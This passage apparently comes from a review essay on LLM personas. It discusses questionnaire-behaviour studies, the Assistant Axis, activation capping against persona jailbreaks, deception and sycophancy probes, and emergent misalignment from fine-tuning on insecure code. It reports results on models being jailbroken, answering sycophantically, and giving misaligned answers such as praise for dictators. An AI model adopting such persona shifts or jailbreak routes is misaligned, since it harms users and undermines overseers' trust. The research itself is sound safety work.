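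The +0.21 correlation is also much weaker evidence than 54 observations would suggest. The items in the Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaire name a policy, and the researchers score behaviour by its fit to that same policy. In the honesty, sycophancy and bias tasks, the observations form two clusters, one for each policy. The correlation then mainly reflects whether the model's behaviour better fits the policy it rates higher, which is close to a single yes-or-no result per model.

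In the card task, by contrast, behaviour varied gradually with the ratings even under a single policy. To remove any general tendency to give high ratings, the researchers also checked whether a bigger difference between a model's ratings of the two policies went with a bigger difference in its behaviour. On this measure, the card task correlation rose from +0.22 to +0.46, while the sycophancy correlation fell from +0.47 to −0.02. The card task may therefore have the best evidence behind it, even though its initial correlation was the lowest of the three.

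### Separate conversations

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the model's ratings are part of the text it continues. A model that has just rated independent judgement highly may stick to its answer on a moral dilemma only because doing so is consistent with the earlier text. This tendency alone would be enough to predict the result, so by the Vickers-Alai test the success gives no reason to believe in a lasting disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, using the same settings.

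The first two columns of figures in the table are correlations between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how closely the two versions of the experiment matched, first in self-reports and then in behaviour.

| Task (and rating used) | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
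| Sycophancy (intention) | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The prediction about sycophancy failed because the behaviour changed. After rating the policy of independent judgement, the models practically never switched their answers. After rating the policy of deferring when uncertain, they switched 43% of the time, and with no questionnaire in the conversation they switched 55% of the time. For Qwen3 235B, behaviour in the two versions of the experiment correlated at −0.96, and no fixed trait score can predict both. If a score correlates at +0.7 with the behaviour in shared conversations, its correlation with the behaviour in separate ones can be at most

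0.7 × (−0.96) + √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ −0.47

Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither dilemmas nor cards, changed what the models did next. With the questionnaire in the conversation, they switched 17% of the time instead of 55% and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Giving a model a personality test therefore changes the behaviour observed later in the same conversation.

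Honesty held up much better on average, but mostly because of three models. In separate conversations, the correlation was +0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, +0.95 for Qwen3 235B and +0.97 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while seven of the other models had correlations of +0.15 or below. Over all four tasks, only 2 of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation, Claude Haiku 4.5 at +0.65 and LLaMA 3.3 70B at +0.66. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

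The result for implicit bias is the most stable, but the correlation is negative, the opposite of what was predicted. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to an effect in people, who sometimes show stronger implicit bias when they try to suppress a bias. There may be a simpler explanation. The two policies were unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting. If the models rate unbiased sorting higher but sort by stereotype regardless of their ratings, their behaviour will fit the policy they rate lower, and this alone gives a negative correlation. When the researchers used the raw bias scores and compared the two policies within each setting, they found only a weak relation of 0.16.

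### Characters assigned by a prompt

Han and colleagues tested whether prompts could give models particular traits. When they told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Prompts that described a self-regulated character raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

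Kocielnik and colleagues gave models thirty short character descriptions from PersonaHub, a large public collection. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not make behaviour match the self-reports. When the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty and rose only from −0.07 to +0.09 for sycophancy. Nine models had lacked a positive correlation across conversations, and none of them gained one.

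This result is stronger evidence against the Big Five than the +0.01 was, because the character prompts removed much of the noise. Openness scores from two conversations now correlated at +0.61, and the items within each Big Five scale were about as consistent with one another as they are in human samples, but the scores still did not predict behaviour.

Other researchers use persona prompts to simulate people, for example to answer a survey as a retired woman in India might. They judge the model by how closely it matches the behaviour of real people who fit the description. A failure may mean only that the model has learned little about such people, so this research bears less directly on realism about personas. But it does test whether a fuller description gives better predictions.

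In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added details such as education, decision style and background. For each persona, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the distance between every pair of personas. The average distance fell as they added detail, although more detail should have made the personas more distinct. It fell from 14.38 to 5.90 in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, by more than half in two other post-trained models, and by 23% to 35% in base models. The researchers call this persona manifold collapse. Rewording the prompts made little difference, and prompt length did not explain the fall.

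Shorter distances alone do not show that the personas have merged, since all the differences between them could shrink in proportion. But the richer personas also gave worse predictions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had groups of simulated people predict whether a company's social media posts would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed profiles of the company's ideal customer were right 52.7% of the time when a language model wrote them and 50.7% when experts did, hardly better than guessing. The lower accuracy may not be due to detail alone, though, because the profiles also describe different people, and those who respond to an airline's posts may not resemble its ideal customer.

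In another test, the researchers picked pairs of human groups that disagreed strongly about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and checked whether the simulated groups disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement was at most +0.30, and for GPT-4o on websites it was −0.37. Selecting only pairs with large disagreements tends to weaken a correlation, but it would not normally turn a positive one negative. Among the attributes used to simulate groups, education worked fairly well for political opinions and gender for moral dilemmas, but adding income or political identity often made the simulation worse.

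Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied single attributes more closely. They had models choose between two answers, A and B. They measured an attribute's effect as the change in log(p(A)/p(B)) when only one statement in the persona prompt changed. For example, if a model chooses A with probability 0.73 when the prompt describes a risk-tolerant person and 0.50 when it describes a cautious one, the effect is about 1.0.

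The researchers measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, to test whether effects in the base model predict those in the post-trained one on held-out questions. Multiplying the base model's effects by a single number predicted the post-trained model's effects fairly well, removing roughly 60% to 80% of the squared error that would come from predicting no effects. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task improved on this by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3, and by less in the others.

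These multipliers transferred poorly to other models. When Zhou and colleagues applied multipliers from one pair of models to another, adjusting only their overall size, the multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made them less accurate, and in all six pairs tested, multipliers refitted to the new wording predicted better. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often did not make the predictions worse.

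An attribute's effect also depends on the rest of the description. In base models, a statement about one trait kept only 2% to 10% of its effect when Zhou and colleagues placed it in a long profile of a person. They could not tell whether this was due to interference from the other traits or to the profile's length and the statement's position. Either way, a word like "cautious" does not contribute a fixed amount to a model's behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who reads a trait profile as a list of separate truths, each with its own predictions. The models also matched people poorly. They got the direction of differences between human groups right 57% to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

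### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a model scores high on agreeableness in a self-report questionnaire, and we predict that it will switch its answer to a moral question when a user disagrees. This prediction assumes that the model is agreeable, that the questionnaire measures agreeableness, that agreeable characters give way on moral questions, and that the model presents the same character in the questionnaire and in the task. If the model doesn't switch, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

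In the sorting task, the models behaved almost identically whether or not they had answered a questionnaire first, so they had a stable tendency that their self-reports got wrong. This refutes the questionnaire as a measure of bias, along with any persona description that relied on it. Other psychological descriptions could still be accurate, because someone who had watched the models sort words could have described them as biased and predicted their later sorting very well.

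For sycophancy, by contrast, a better questionnaire would not have helped, because in some models the behaviour itself reversed when the questionnaire was absent. The false assumption was that a model is equally sycophantic across contexts. A realist could replace it with a narrower claim, for instance that the model gives way unless the conversation already contains a commitment to independence. This claim still describes a disposition, but not one that sounds much like a personality trait.

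To refute a trait, researchers would have to set aside self-reports and test whether the behaviours the trait should produce occur together. For example, they could score a model's considerateness in many ordinary conversations and see whether the score predicts how it treats people in unfamiliar tasks. If it does, the trait is not refuted, even if every questionnaire about it fails. The correlations Kocielnik and colleagues report do not test this, because they are between self-reports and behaviour or between two rounds of the same task.

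Han and colleagues took their assumption about what agreeable characters do from research on people, so it is also open to doubt. Post-training might produce a model that is warm in tone but firm on moral questions. A realist can allow for this, but to avoid relying on hindsight, they have to establish the link between trait and behaviour in some models and use it to predict the behaviour of others. The poor transfer that Zhou and colleagues found suggests this will often be difficult.

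Realists can also reply that broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, and that few psychologists conclude that people have no personalities. A weak relation with each act can add up to a strong one over many. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of 25 acts, and the acts have nothing else in common, so that any two of them correlate at 0.2² = 0.04. The correlation between the trait and the average of the 25 acts is then

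0.2 × √25 / √(1 + 24 × 0.04) ≈ 0.71

On this view, four or five tasks are far too few to test a trait like agreeableness. This is a good reply to anyone who expected a Big Five score to predict how many cards a model turns over, but it works only if the trait correlates at least weakly with each act. If that correlation is 0.01, as it was on average for the Big Five, the same calculation gives only 0.05. A realist who wants to keep the Big Five therefore has to argue that the questionnaire is a bad measure of traits that the models do have. Researchers could test this by measuring the traits from activations, without relying on the model's answers about itself.

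The predictions that held are few and narrow. Attitudes to confidence predicted how three models rated their confidence in a separate conversation, ratings of risk policies correlated modestly with the number of cards turned over, and biased sorting in one conversation predicted biased sorting in another. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the correlations that held across separate conversations to a shared internal state that training produced and that shapes both self-report and behaviour. But they measured no activations, so they have not linked these predictions to a persona direction or to anything else inside the models. They explain that the largest commercial models do not allow such measurements. LLaMA 3.3 70B does, however, and it had the highest correlation for honesty. A researcher could compute a direction for well-calibrated confidence from unrelated material and measure the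 model's position along it during the questionnaire and again during the task. If a shared state exists and this direction captures it, the position should predict both the ratings and the behaviour, and ablating the direction should weaken the relation between them.

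## Measurements of activations: how few dimensions personas occupy

Anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) can measure its activations without asking it about itself. Such measurements can show that the model's internal state differs between personas, and those taken before the model answers may also help predict the answer. But the measurements cannot show that the model uses the difference to decide what to write. For example, a model playing a ghost will probably write about death more often, and with fewer bullet points, than a model playing an accountant. Both differences affect the average activation, so a direction that separates the two roles could reflect either.

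### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for the main differences between personas in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of their 275 roles, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second model labelled each response as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some attributes of the role) or no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the full role-play responses, and separately over those of the partial ones, if there were at least ten responses of that type. This produced 448 averages for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

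They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In this invented example, four roles have two-dimensional activations with a mean of (0, 0).

| Role | Activation | Position along (0.6, 0.8) | Position along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (10, 5) | 10 | 5 |
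| Reviewer | (2, 11) | 10 | −5 |
| Ghost | (−2, −11) | −10 | 5 |
| Bard | (−10, −5) | −10 | −5 |

The variance along a direction is the average squared position, which is 100 for (0.6, 0.8) and 25 for (0.8, −0.6). No direction has a variance above 100, so (0.6, 0.8) is the first component, and it accounts for 100/125 = 80% of the total. The calculation doesn't use the names of the roles, so the researcher has to notice that the consultant and the reviewer are at one end and the ghost and the bard at the other, and decide what to call the difference.

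In the real data, Gemma needed 4 components to reach 70% of the variance, Qwen 8 and Llama 19. These numbers are small, since Llama would have needed about 260 if its averages had varied equally in every available direction.

### What the first component measures

The models have separate activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues could not compare their components directly. Instead, they calculated the cosine similarity between each role and a component, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They then checked whether the same roles scored high in different models. The roles' scores on the first component had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end of this component, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other.

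The later components were less similar across models. The second components of Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89 and roughly separated collective beings, such as a swarm, from individuals, such as a teenager. Gemma's second component correlated with theirs at less than 0.61 and looked more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and neither was much like Gemma's. Lu and colleagues put question marks after the names they gave the third components.

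They interpret the first component as similarity to the default assistant. They left the default assistant out of the analysis and added it afterwards. On the first component, it was 3% of the way in from the edge of the range of roles, and on the next nine it was between 27% and 50% of the way in.

The selection of responses may have helped produce this result. Since there were only 275 roles, at least 102 of Llama's 377 averages and 188 of Qwen's 463 must come from partial role-play, in which the model still identified itself as an AI. The data therefore already contained a division between more and less assistant-like responses. The result also did not appear in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default assistant was not at either end.

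Researchers can calculate an Assistant Axis by subtraction in any model, so its existence is no evidence that similarity to the assistant is a major difference between personas. The evidence is that the axis overlaps with the first component, which could have been a different direction. At the middle layer of the three main models, the cosine similarity between them was above 0.71. This is far more than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but 0.71² is about 0.5, so up to half of the axis's squared length could lie outside the first component. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction.

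Lu and colleagues also ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through its base version. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. So the base model already distinguishes text by an assistant-like author from text by a bard, though this doesn't show that it has an assistant character of its own.

### Traits, angels and demons

To see whether the result depended on using roles, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with persona directions for 240 traits. Reaching 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama. The components were more similar across models than those for roles, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three.

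The first trait component ran from words such as "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" at one end to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The Big Five model of human personality treats conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability as separate traits, but this component combines them, apparently because developers want an assistant to have all three.

The default assistants also differ. Gemma's is close to traits such as "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's is closer to "patient" and "diplomatic". A model's position on the first component is therefore evidence of how similar its present persona is to its own default assistant, but not of whether it is conscientious or kind. A position far from the assistant doesn't imply malice either. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although a model playing the demon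 gives more harmful answers.

The researchers tested this with 2,750 opening exchanges, in each of which the model played one of the 275 roles and answered an innocuous question. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests. The first response's position along the Assistant Axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, with harm more common further from the assistant end. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Harmful answers very rarely followed responses close to the assistant end, so position is quite informative there. Further out, the word "demon" adds information that position lacks. This resembles the invented outcome in which the persona description improved on a forecast from one direction, though here the researchers had told the model which character to play.

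### Drift and capping

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models drifted in therapy-like conversations and in conversations about the nature of AI, but stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding and, for the most part, writing.

A response's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. A statistical model using only the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous response. In one conversation, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. Several requests for ordinary explanations brought its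 activations back into the assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The assistant character may have returned, or the axis may partly measure differences between kinds of text, such as explanations and backstories.

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful answers by activation capping, which sets a minimum for the position along the axis. If h is the activation, v the unit direction of the axis and τ the minimum, the rule is

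h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. For example, the activation (2, 1) is 2 units along (0.6, 0.8). If τ is 5, capping adds the missing 3 units and gives (3.8, 3.4). An activation already at 5 or more stays as it is. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in the responses they had collected, and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

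Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 pairings of a jailbreak persona with a harmful question, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new jailbreaks.

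The models also still gave many harmful answers with capping. Without it, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction leaves about 26% to 35%. When the same questions were asked without a jailbreak, at most 4.5% of the answers were harmful. So keeping the model near its usual position on this axis does not fully restore its usual behaviour. The jailbreak must also change activations in other directions or other layers.

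### How low is the number of dimensions?

The figures 4, 8 and 19 depend on the list of roles and the way of counting. The 70% threshold is arbitrary. In the example with the consultant and the ghost, one component is enough to reach 70%, but reaching 85% requires two.

One alternative that needs no threshold is the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the components. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one of them dominates. In the example it is 125²/(100² + 25²) ≈ 1.5. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this measure on a Qwen3 model and finds that fine-tuning on insecure code lowers it, especially in the layers closest to the output. A count made before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards.

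*PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that personas occupy between 15 and 23 dimensions in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two methods agree on this estimate, one that counts the components too large to be noise and one that uses the distances between neighbouring points. But the study also finds that personas lie on a curved surface, which complicates any count based on straight directions because a curved shape can need more components than it has dimensions. For example, an angle is enough to locate a point on a circle, but principal component analysis finds two equally large components. Curvature also means that a direction separating two personas in one region may not separate similar ones elsewhere.

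The choice of personas matters even more. If we keep only the consultant and the reviewer from the example, they differ entirely along (0.8, −0.6), previously the minor direction. A list of roles with fewer ghosts and leviathans might also have a different first component. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) started from a set that included refusing, being frustrated, two national cultures and writing with emoji. Its first component ran from refusal to frustration, which the paper interprets as how far a persona constrains behaviour. A short list also limits how many dimensions can be found. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found participation ratios of 1.85 to 3.74 for eight styles of reasoning, where the maximum possible was 8.

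The direction measured for the assistant also depends on the language of the prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) calculated this direction in many languages and compared each result with the English Assistant Axis. The average cosine similarity was 0.725 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.604 for those with little.

Averaging also lowers the number of dimensions. Suppose that single responses in the example also vary with their subject matter, with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 further directions. The first component then accounts for 100/1,125, or 9%, of the variance in single responses. Averaging 1,000 independent responses per role divides the added variance by 1,000 and raises the first component's share to 100/126, or 79%, although the model is the same. Lu and colleagues averaged up to 1,200 responses per role. In 18,777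 single responses from ordinary chats, the components of their persona space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. This share is low partly because most ordinary chats involve only the default assistant, so a fairer test would use single responses from many roles.

Some of the variation that averaging removes may be part of the persona. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) examined neurons associated with personality in two 8-billion-parameter models. Within one personality domain, the largest differences between situations were of the same order of magnitude as the differences between distinct personalities. A forecast based only on a persona's average position would miss these differences. The behavioural experiments suggest that they matter, since the same model could be sycophantic in one context and firm in another.

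The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, which is that after averaging, most of the variation among a few hundred prompted roles or traits lies in between a handful and a couple of dozen directions. This is enough for some purposes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that if language models have minds at all, a persona is one of the strongest candidates for what such a mind would be. They rely on research showing that personas have a repeatable basis in the activations, which could be true with 4 dimensions or 20. But a selective realist who hopes to replace a persona description with a short list of numbers needs those numbers to predict single responses, and the share of variance among averages doesn't show that they can.

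### Big Five scores from activations

The failure of Big Five self-reports to predict behaviour left open whether the models have such traits and the questionnaires measure them badly. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure the traits from activations instead. For each trait, they compute the two averages behind a persona direction, m₊ and m₋, and a third under neutral prompts, m₀. They then calculate how far the neutral average lies along the way from m₋ to m₊:

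c = ⟨m₀ − m₋, m₊ − m₋⟩ / ⟨m₊ − m₋, m₊ − m₋⟩

A second model scores the responses under the promoting and suppressing prompts from 0 to 100. The trait score lies a fraction c of the way from the average score under the suppressing prompts to the average under the promoting prompts. For example, if m₋ is (1, 1), m₊ is (4, 5) and m₀ is (2, 3), then c = 11/25 = 0.44. If the average scores are 10 and 90, the trait score is 10 + 0.44 × 80 ≈ 45.

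Ma and colleagues call a score "stable" if it changes little when they reword the prompts. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5-7B, with the standard deviation over ten sets of prompts after each mean.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged free answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
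| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |

The scores from activations are clearly the steadiest for the first three traits. But steady scores can still be wrong, and the four methods disagree about the level of extraversion by up to 24 points. To find out which is right, someone would have to compare the scores with behaviour in tasks that were not used for scoring. Ma and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their main claim as a reduction in variance. If the behaviour itself changes with the context, a score that never changes could be a disadvantage.

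They also offer a mathematical theory of why the method works, but it assumes much of what is in question, including that trait scores respond almost linearly to small movements along the trait's direction. One theorem also assumes that the five trait directions are at right angles, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such directions can be correlated. *PERSONA* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". It attributes these correlations to stereotypes in the training text. If so, a model with a high reading for "careless" may be outgoing rather than careless.

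Broad traits have directions, just as narrow ones do. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, lists 53 traits, including all of the Big Five as well as "evil" and "sycophantic". A selective realist must keep only the parts of a persona description whose directions predict something new, because keeping every part that has a direction would bring back the trait profiles whose predictions failed.

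### Probes in persona coordinates

Attempts to detect deception offer a test of this kind. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to classify a response as, say, deceptive or honest. Probes often work well on their training dataset and badly on others, because they rely on accidental features such as the format of the prompts. If deception in different settings involves similar personas, a probe restricted to persona directions should have fewer such features to rely on.

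Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.2-3B. They prompted the model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and applied principal component analysis to the average activations. They did the same for five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic characters. They then used ten existing datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy, to compare probes trained on the full activations with probes trained only on each response's positions along the first three components.

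Three-number probes trained on one dataset and tested on another did better than the full probes for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where the full probes had been weakest. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the three-number probes were sometimes worse, as expected if the full probes relied on features peculiar to that dataset. Some of the comparisons are very uncertain because the test sets are small, ranging from 22 to 201 responses. Probes are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random deceptive response above a random honest one, and with 22 responses, an estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11.

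The gains could also have a simpler explanation. With at most 599 training examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the data, and cutting its input to almost any three numbers would reduce that risk. Crediting the persona directions requires showing that they do better than other sets of three directions. Mahadik and Skapars compared them with random directions and with the main components of each dataset, but they base their conclusions mostly on the comparison with full activations.

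Mahadik and Skapars's sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The persona directions narrowed this gap. "Sycophantic" may therefore cover two different things in this model, or the grouping may be a product of how they built the directions, as they acknowledge.

A test without any trained probe gives better evidence. Mahadik and Skapars scored the responses in all ten datasets by their position along the first component, or along the difference between the average harmful and harmless persona. Both directions separated harmful from harmless responses better than chance on most datasets. They came from role-play alone and still worked on material collected for other purposes, which the Big Five directions have not yet done. But the researchers had explored several families of deceptive characters before settling on these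 eight, so hindsight may have influenced the choice.

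## Interventions: what steering, ablation and fine-tuning show

A persona direction can predict harmful answers without helping to produce them, as a barometer predicts rain. To find out whether a model uses the direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change too.

The philosophical case for this kind of evidence comes from Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Hacking describes physicists looking for fractions of an electron's charge on a small niobium ball, whose charge they adjusted by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He thought that people who can use electrons as a tool for investigating something else have the best possible reason to believe that electrons exist, even if current theories of them turn out to be wrong.

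The main objection is that people can manipulate a thing successfully while misdescribing it. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly and mice survived longer than in ordinary air. The gas was oxygen, but he called it dephlogisticated air because he believed it was air without phlogiston. Priestley could make the gas, store it and experiment with it. This was good evidence that his jars contained something unusual, but no evidence for phlogiston.

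This objection applies even more strongly to persona directions. When a researcher adds a list of numbers to a model's activations, the numbers are there because the researcher put them there. The experiment still has to show that the model uses the same direction without steering, and that a word like "malicious" describes what the direction does.

### Steering and training

The method of finding persona directions by subtracting averages comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which studied evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Adding the direction for a trait made the models' answers score higher on that trait. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on several datasets and measured how far each dataset moved the activations along each direction. This movement correlated with the strength of the matching trait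 in the answers (r = 0.76 to 0.97).

This was a fairly hard test to pass, since the directions came from the models before fine-tuning. But each trait also correlated with movement along the other traits' directions, at 0.34 to 0.86. Part of the success may therefore come from something the three directions share, rather than from anything specific to evil or sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding a trait's direction during fine-tuning made the model less likely to acquire the trait. The harmful data push the model towards the trait, but the added direction already supplies it, so fitting the data requires less change to the weights. When the researchers stopped adding the direction, the model showed the trait about as much as it had before fine-tuning. Penalising movement along the direction did not work, because the model came to represent the same trait along other directions.

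To find out when such directions first appear, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from checkpoints saved at different points in OLMo-3-7B's pre-training. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although humour had barely emerged even by the end. Early directions also steered the finished chat model, so post-training had not created them. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training hardly affected the finished model.

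A large push in almost any direction can disturb a model's answers, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran controls with random directions and shuffled labels. The earliest directions in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, so quite different directions can steer a model towards the same trait.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test of persona descriptions, because the training data and the later behaviour concern different subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The rate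 also varied between models, from about 50% in GPT-4.1 to 4.7% in an open Qwen coding model.

When the same code appeared as teaching material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This supports a description in terms of character, because someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is untrustworthy, while someone who writes them for a class is not. A forecaster who looked only at the code would have expected the same result in both cases.

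This result has not held up everywhere. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-14B on both datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first training step favoured misaligned answers more when the code was not educational, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. So in this model, the apparent intention behind the code slightly affected training, but an educational purpose did not visibly reduce misaligned answers.

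Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Researchers don't have to supply trait words in advance, but they do have to interpret the features afterwards. Wang and colleagues found a feature that responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and called it a "toxic persona" feature. Steering with it could produce or suppress emergent misalignment.

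Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, and read descriptions of the features that differed most. Of the 126 features they selected for steering, 25 produced misalignment. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning the same model made at most 35% misaligned. Random features from the same lists almost never had this effect in the three models where the researchers tried them, so steering in general does not explain the result.

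Two findings weaken the support these results give to the idea of a single malicious character. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment: fantasies of world domination, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Also, how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict how well that feature could produce misalignment. A feature can therefore have a large effect when researchers add it, even if it is not what fine-tuning mainly changed.

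Reducing misalignment is even weaker evidence about its cause. Vetter and colleagues lowered the rate of misalignment in one Gemma 2 model from 27.5% to about 1% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. But strengthening this feature may crowd out harmful answers whatever was producing them, so the drop doesn't show that a weakness in the feature caused the misalignment.

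Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents were about villains, manipulation or domination, though the sarcasm features responded to mockery on many subjects. The documents were a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers have not published, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it.

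Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents produced rates of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such text attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. That would fit Marks and colleagues' account, in which post-training selects and refines a character. However, the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text could also explain the higher rates.

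### Adding and removing directions

If a model uses a direction to produce harmful answers, adding the direction should cause such answers and removing it should prevent them. Two studies tested both predictions on Qwen 2.5 models.

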